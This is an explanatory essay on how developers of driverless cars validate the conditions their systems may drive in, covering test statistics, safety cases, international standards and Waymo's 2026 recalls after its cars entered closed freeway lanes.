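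Suppose a developer declares that its system may drive on freeways by day and night. Its test cars have driven 2 million freeway miles but have met only 40 lane closures, all of which they handled correctly. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate at closures could be as high as 1 in 13. That may be acceptable in a car with a trained supervisor at the wheel, but not in a driverless one. Closures are therefore inside the declared domain but outside the validity range for driverless use. The developer can collect more evidence about closures or remove them from the domain.

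Bringing the two into line takes five steps:

1. List the conditions in which the car is to drive.
2. Check that the labels and demonstrations cover them.
3. Test each condition, and the combinations most likely to cause trouble.
4. Set out in a safety case why the results justify driving in these conditions.
5. Restrict or stop the car everywhere else.

### Describing the conditions

ISO 34503, a 2023 international standard, sets out a common way to describe a domain. It sorts conditions into scenery (such as road types, junctions and roadworks), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the car's own speed). New UN rules on automated driving require a similar description. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft rules, the description must include geographic limits,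 road characteristics, weather, lighting and other road users.

Engineers need to define the conditions in measurable terms. A car can compare a rain limit of 10 millimetres an hour with a sensor reading or a weather report, but it can't check "no heavy rain". Many limits depend on each other. A car at 100 km/h that brakes at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared needs about 129 metres to stop, not counting reaction time. If fog cuts visibility to 80 metres, the car has to stay below about 79 km/h to stop within the distance it can see. A maximum speed for each visibility is therefore more useful than separate limits for speed and fog.

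The developer also has to decide whether the car may drive in conditions that nobody listed. If it may, a flooded lane is permitted until someone adds flooding to the list of exclusions. A car restricted to listed conditions will stop for many new but harmless ones.

On April 20, 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because the software might let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, according to NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall (2026). While engineers worked on the software, Waymo narrowed the domain by tightening its weather limits and changing its maps.

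### Checking what the training data cover

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it use the safety requirements to determine what their datasets must contain, look for gaps, and keep checking the data and the system's behaviour after release.

Labels and demonstrations need separate checks, because a condition can have plenty of one and none of the other. A dataset may contain 50,000 labelled cones from city streets but no recording of a driver moving out of a closed freeway lane. Another may contain recordings of drivers passing hundreds of closures but no labelled cones, because the label specification had no class for them.

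The following table shows what such a check might look like for an invented robotaxi. The last column is the highest failure rate that the test results leave plausible, at 95% confidence:

| Condition | Labels | Demonstrations | Closed-loop tests | Failure rate could be |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City street, day, dry | 40,000 scenes | 900 hours | 1 failure in 20,000 | 1 in 4,200 |
| City street, night, rain | 2,000 scenes | 35 hours | 0 failures in 600 | 1 in 200 |
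| Freeway, night, lane closed by cones | 60 scenes from 4 sites | 1 hour | 3 failures in 50 | 1 in 7 |

A manager who saw only the number of failures might prefer the second row to the first, although the evidence for the first is 20 times stronger. In the third row, the number of sites matters more than the number of scenes, because sixty scenes from four closures show only four arrangements of cones, which a network can memorise.

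### Testing combinations

Testing each condition separately isn't enough. A detector may cope with darkness and with rain, yet fail on a wet road at night, when headlights reflect off the surface. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Here are six conditions with only four values each:

| Condition | Values |
| --- | --- |
| Road | Residential street, main road, rural road, freeway |
| Light | Day, dusk, lit night, unlit night |
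| Weather | Dry, rain, fog, snow |
| Traffic | None, light, dense, stationary |
| Temporary control | None, cones, hand signals, flashing lights |
| Special road users | None, pedestrians, cyclists, emergency vehicles |

Six driving conditions with four possible values each give 4⁶, or 4,096, combinations. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, so testing every combination would take more than 12 million runs. A simulator might be able to run that many, but its results depend on how well it reproduces real images and traffic.

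Engineers can test many combinations of conditions in a few runs if they choose the runs well. The table contains 240 pairs of values, such as fog with hand signals, and about 20 runs can include every pair. A set of 64 runs can include every combination of three values. Those 64 runs contain only a quarter of the combinations of four, however, so they could easily miss a fault that needs a freeway, darkness, rain and cones together. Even a run that includes the right conditions has a 90% chance of missing a fault that occurs in only one out of ten runs under those conditions.

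Engineers must therefore judge which combinations are worth thousands of runs. One consideration is how often the car will meet each combination. Suppose 30% of a fleet's miles are at night, 5% in rain, 15% on freeways and 0.5% beside closed lanes. If these conditions were independent, all four would occur together in about 11 miles per million. The real figure is higher because road crews often close freeway lanes at night, when there is less traffic.

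### Hazards without a broken part

In many of these failures, no component is faulty. For example, the camera works and the software runs as written, but the network doesn't recognise a person under an umbrella. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard, covers such hazards and foreseeable misuse by people. It sorts scenarios into four groups by whether they are known and whether the system's behaviour in them is hazardous.

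Developers can fix the known hazardous scenarios or exclude them from the domain. Finding the unknown ones takes road driving, varied simulation and reports of incidents. The table of combinations doesn't help find them, because all 4,096 are built from values that someone already thought of, and a flooded road isn't among them.

Under a statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate, the probability that the next event will be of a new type is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of events seen. If engineers review 1,000 unusual events and 30 of them are the only one of their type, the next event has about a 3% chance of being a type they haven't seen. The estimate holds only if later events come from the same conditions, so it isn't useful for a city the cars haven't driven in. It also doesn't measure how dangerous the new types will be.

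### Writing the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL, lists what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle has to address. It requires independent assessment but doesn't set a number of test miles or a pass mark. Developers must also choose measurements that would show, once the cars are in use, if a claim in the safety case was wrong.

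Take the claim that a car won't enter a closed freeway lane. It might rest on three smaller claims:

- The company learns of planned closures and routes its cars around them.
- Perception recognises cones and closure signs early enough for the car to change lanes.
- The planner treats a row of cones as a boundary, even when another hazard is nearby.

Each claim needs its own evidence. If engineers tested the planner only in simulated closures with no other traffic, their evidence doesn't cover the last part of the third claim. Seeing even one car drive between the cones to avoid another hazard would then be reason enough for them to revisit the argument.

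One weakness of a safety case is that the developer writes it. A long, well-organised document can make thin evidence look convincing, so an assessor needs access to the test data as well as the text. Setting limits in advance also helps, because a developer that has written down how many closed-lane entries would disprove its claim will find it harder to dismiss each one as unusual.

### Keeping the car inside the range

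A dispatcher can enforce some limits before a trip begins by refusing routes on certain roads or through forecast storms. Other conditions change during the trip, so the car has to detect them itself. This is difficult. Scores for unfamiliar inputs raise many false alarms, and NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's software recognises poor visibility in time. A check such as Waymo's validation layer can keep a car out of a closed lane only if something has detected the closure.

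Stopping isn't always safe. A car that stops in a freeway lane because of sudden fog may cause a crash, so it needs to leave at an earlier exit or reach a wide shoulder. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, has a separate section on driving at the boundaries of the domain.

### The UN rules in late 2026

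On June 24, 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers will have to run an audited safety management system, show that their test environments are credible, monitor and report how the cars perform in use, and record safety-relevant data. The system will have to drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

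The forum approved two texts under different treaties, with different legal effects. UN Regulation No. 185 provides for approvals that participating countries recognise, and it is not yet in force. In a notice dated July 30, 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's members six months to object. The regulation takes effect after that period unless more than a fifth of them object, so the earliest date is late January 2027. UN News had expected the process to take about a month.

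The other text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, comes under an agreement that includes the United States. Each country decides whether to put the text into national law. Sidley's lawyers wrote in March that it would not automatically change US law, and that the US would almost certainly not adopt it as a regulation.

According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained to the forum in March that both texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with a pass mark. Sidley points out that the global text sets no quantitative performance requirements. This leaves room for designs that regulators haven't foreseen, but officials have to judge whether a company's evidence is good enough, and two authorities could disagree about the same closed-lane tests.

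### How many miles are enough

Road mileage looks like the most direct evidence of safety. Suppose fatalities occur independently at a rate of r per mile. The probability of having none in n miles is then

P = e^(−rn)

When rn = 3, this is about 5%, which is where the 3/n rule comes from.

In the US, about 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven. To show a lower rate, a fleet needs to drive 250 million miles (3/0.000000012) without a fatality. Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND did the same calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016) with the slightly lower rate of the time and got 275 million miles. Driving that far would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, running day and night at 25 mph.

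A single fatality raises the required distance to about 395 million miles, and two raise it to about 525 million. Deaths caused by another driver count too, because the human rate includes them. Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. But in January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and a person in another vehicle died. Waymo's mileage is therefore not enough for this proof, even though nobody would blame its car for the death.

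The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same, but developers keep updating the software. Suppose 4,000 cars each drive 1,500 miles a week, and the developer releases a major update every eight weeks. Each version then collects 48 million miles. Even without a fatality, that only rules out fatality rates above 6.25 per 100 million miles, five times the human rate. If miles driven on earlier versions don't count, each version is replaced before there is enough evidence to show that it matches the human rate.

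Injury crashes are common enough to measure for each version of the system. If people have four per million miles, then 750,000 miles without one are enough to show a lower rate. Using this result to judge the risk of fatal crashes requires a further assumption that a system with fewer injury crashes also has fewer fatal ones.

In practice, developers argue that some of the old evidence still applies. They can replay old recordings through both versions and review every moment where the plans differ. This comparison is more convincing when most of the software is unchanged than when they have retrained one large network, because retraining can change the network's output in any situation. In the LaWanle study, training that repaired one kind of turn lowered the pass rate in another simulator by 17 percentage points. Replays also run in open loop, so they miss errors that build up as the system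 drives.

A recall over school buses shows the problem on real roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo tied the fault to software it used from its August 20, 2025, release until its November 5 release. Miles driven before August could not have shown how that software would behave. Reuters' report in Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), says NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the remedy had worked, because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

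When a company adds a new road type, the software may stay the same while the relevant mileage drops almost to zero. Knutsson reports in *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* that Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Suppose a company has driven 270 million miles, 10 million of them on freeways, with no freeway fatalities. The upper bound on its freeway fatality rate is then 30 per 100 million miles, 25 times the US average. The city miles are still useful evidence about detecting a car ahead, but they provide much less evidence about merging or about cones at 65 mph. A crash at 100 km/h also involves more than six times the energy of one at 40 km/h.

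### Waymo's freeway closures

Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways twice in 2026 because they had driven into closed lanes. The information on events up to June comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted on June 17, and from an amended version that NHTSA received on July 2. The autumn counts come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* by Rivers (2026), who read the later filing.

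| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 11 and 19 | In six events in Phoenix, cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes | Waymo restricted freeway driving again |
| June 17 | Waymo filed a recall of 3,871 vehicles | It resumed freeway driving from June 25 and had updated all driverless-capable vehicles by June 29 |
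| October 1 to November 6 | Eight closed-lane events | Waymo changed the software on November 6 |
| November 9 | Three cars entered lanes closed off with cones | California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide |
| November 19 | Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles | It was still working on the remedy for closed lanes |

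Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, but the California Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The department also cited an incident on Highway 280, where a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

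The accounts differ on when Waymo cars entered closed lanes. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the three entries on Highway 101 that led to the ban to November 5, before the software change. Waymo's filing lists three entries on November 9, after the change. These may be the same events with one wrong date, or two separate groups. Either way, according to the filing as quoted in Wilkins' *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026), cars entered closed lanes three days after a change meant to "reduce exposure" to them.

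The second November recall concerns people directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car followed an officer's directions, something then temporarily blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed. Waymo completed an update on November 6, before it filed the recall.

### What the filings establish about causes

Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank in its June report to NHTSA. In the description of the defect, it said its cars might enter construction zones because the system wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" didn't recognise the zone. That wording covers both a car that doesn't recognise a closure and one that recognises it and drives in anyway, which are different problems. The Phoenix events are the only ones for which Waymo stated plainly that the cars hadn't recognised the closures.

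The June remedy addressed both problems. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and made the car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help. In the November filing, Waymo again included both problems when it described the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes.

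None of this shows whether labels, demonstrations or planning were at fault. Waymo's engineers could use the cars' logs to narrow down the cause. If the cones are missing from the object list, they should check detection, and then whether the training labels included cones arranged this way. If the cones are listed but the lane still counts as open, the system failed to connect a row of cones with a closed lane. If the system marked the lane as closed, they can remove the other hazard in simulation and see whether the car stays out. Even then, they would have to retrain with different examples or penalties to learn which training signal was responsible.

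The same goes for the officer. Perception may have lost track of them, or the planner may have stopped applying their last signal once they were out of sight. Uber's software in Tempe also lost information from one moment to the next, but that similarity isn't evidence about Waymo's design.

After the June recall, Philip Koopman, the main author of UL 4600, argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that the failed fixes cast doubt on Waymo's process for validating them. The November entries strengthen this criticism. Koopman also asked whether a switch to end-to-end learning was making faults harder to fix, but the filings contain no answer.

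### An average and a rare condition

Waymo has strong evidence that its cars crash less than people do overall. It analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, Fortune reported in November 2026.

Kusano and colleagues at Waymo described the method in a 2025 paper on the first 56.7 million miles. They counted the crashes Waymo had reported to NHTSA, regardless of fault, and divided them by miles driven. They calculated the human rate from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same cities. They then raised the human rate to account for injury crashes not reported to the police, and weighted it towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. That version covered only surface streets, not freeways.

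This is a reasonable way to compare averages. The adjustment for unreported crashes is uncertain, and the company analysed its own product, but the crash reports are public, so others can check them. The difference is too large to be due to chance. If people have four injury crashes per million miles, they would have 1,080 over this distance, and Waymo's cars would have about 194. Random variation in the 194 would only change the reduction to between about 80% and 85%.

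Suppose 100,000 of those miles were beside closed freeway lanes, and Waymo's cars crashed there ten times as often as human drivers do. They would have about four crashes where human drivers would have 0.4. Waymo's total would rise from 194 to 198, and the reduction would fall from 82% to 81.7%. The average would be almost the same whether the cars handled closures well or badly.

The closed-lane events didn't affect the crash statistic, since none of them caused an injury. Such a statistic counts a dangerous manoeuvre only when it causes harm. It also combines risks to different people, so fewer crashes at city junctions can improve the total without making road workers behind the cones much safer.

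The filings also don't show that people are safer around closures. Human drivers enter closed lanes too, and a fair comparison would need the number of closures that they and Waymo's cars each passed correctly. Without those numbers, Waymo's eleven events in October and November don't give a failure rate. They do show that the fault kept coming back after Waymo had changed its software twice, which is enough to put closures outside the validity range.

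### Returning an incident to training and testing

The restriction should come first, because a fix takes weeks and the cars may meet the same condition the next night. After that, the developer can work through the incident as follows:

1. Save the logs of every car that met the closure, including those that stayed out.
2. Find the first output that was wrong.
3. Search older recordings for similar scenes, since many will have ended without anyone noticing a problem.
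4. Add the missing training signal. This may be a label that marks a lane as closed, a demonstration of leaving it, or a penalty for crossing a row of cones.
5. Rebuild the closure in simulation, and vary the spacing of the cones, the light and the other traffic.
6. Run all the older tests again, in case the fix has damaged something else.
7. Update the domain and the safety case, and bring the cars back in stages.

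If the fourth step changes the label specification, older recordings also need new labels. Otherwise the network trains on some scenes where a row of cones is labeled as closing a lane and others where it is not.

Engineers also have to split the recordings by location, so that some closures are kept out of training entirely. If seven cars record the same closure, and six of the recordings go into training and one into the test, a good result may only show that the network has memorized the site. The test also has to cover many locations, because even a planner that passed all 85 routes in *WorkIng*, the roadworks benchmark, could still fail at up to 3.5% of similar sites.

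A developer deciding when to return its cars to the freeway should count closures rather than miles, because most freeway miles have no closure. To show that the cars enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 closures, the developer needs about 3,000 independent closures without an entry. A week without incidents is weak evidence if the cars passed only 50 closures. Routing the cars around every known closure is sensible, but it slows the collection of evidence.

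California's restriction stays in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to the permits for both driverless service and driverless testing. New freeway evidence from California will therefore have to come from simulation or from cars with a person ready to take over. When that person steers away from the cones, engineers still have to work out whether the car would have done so by itself.
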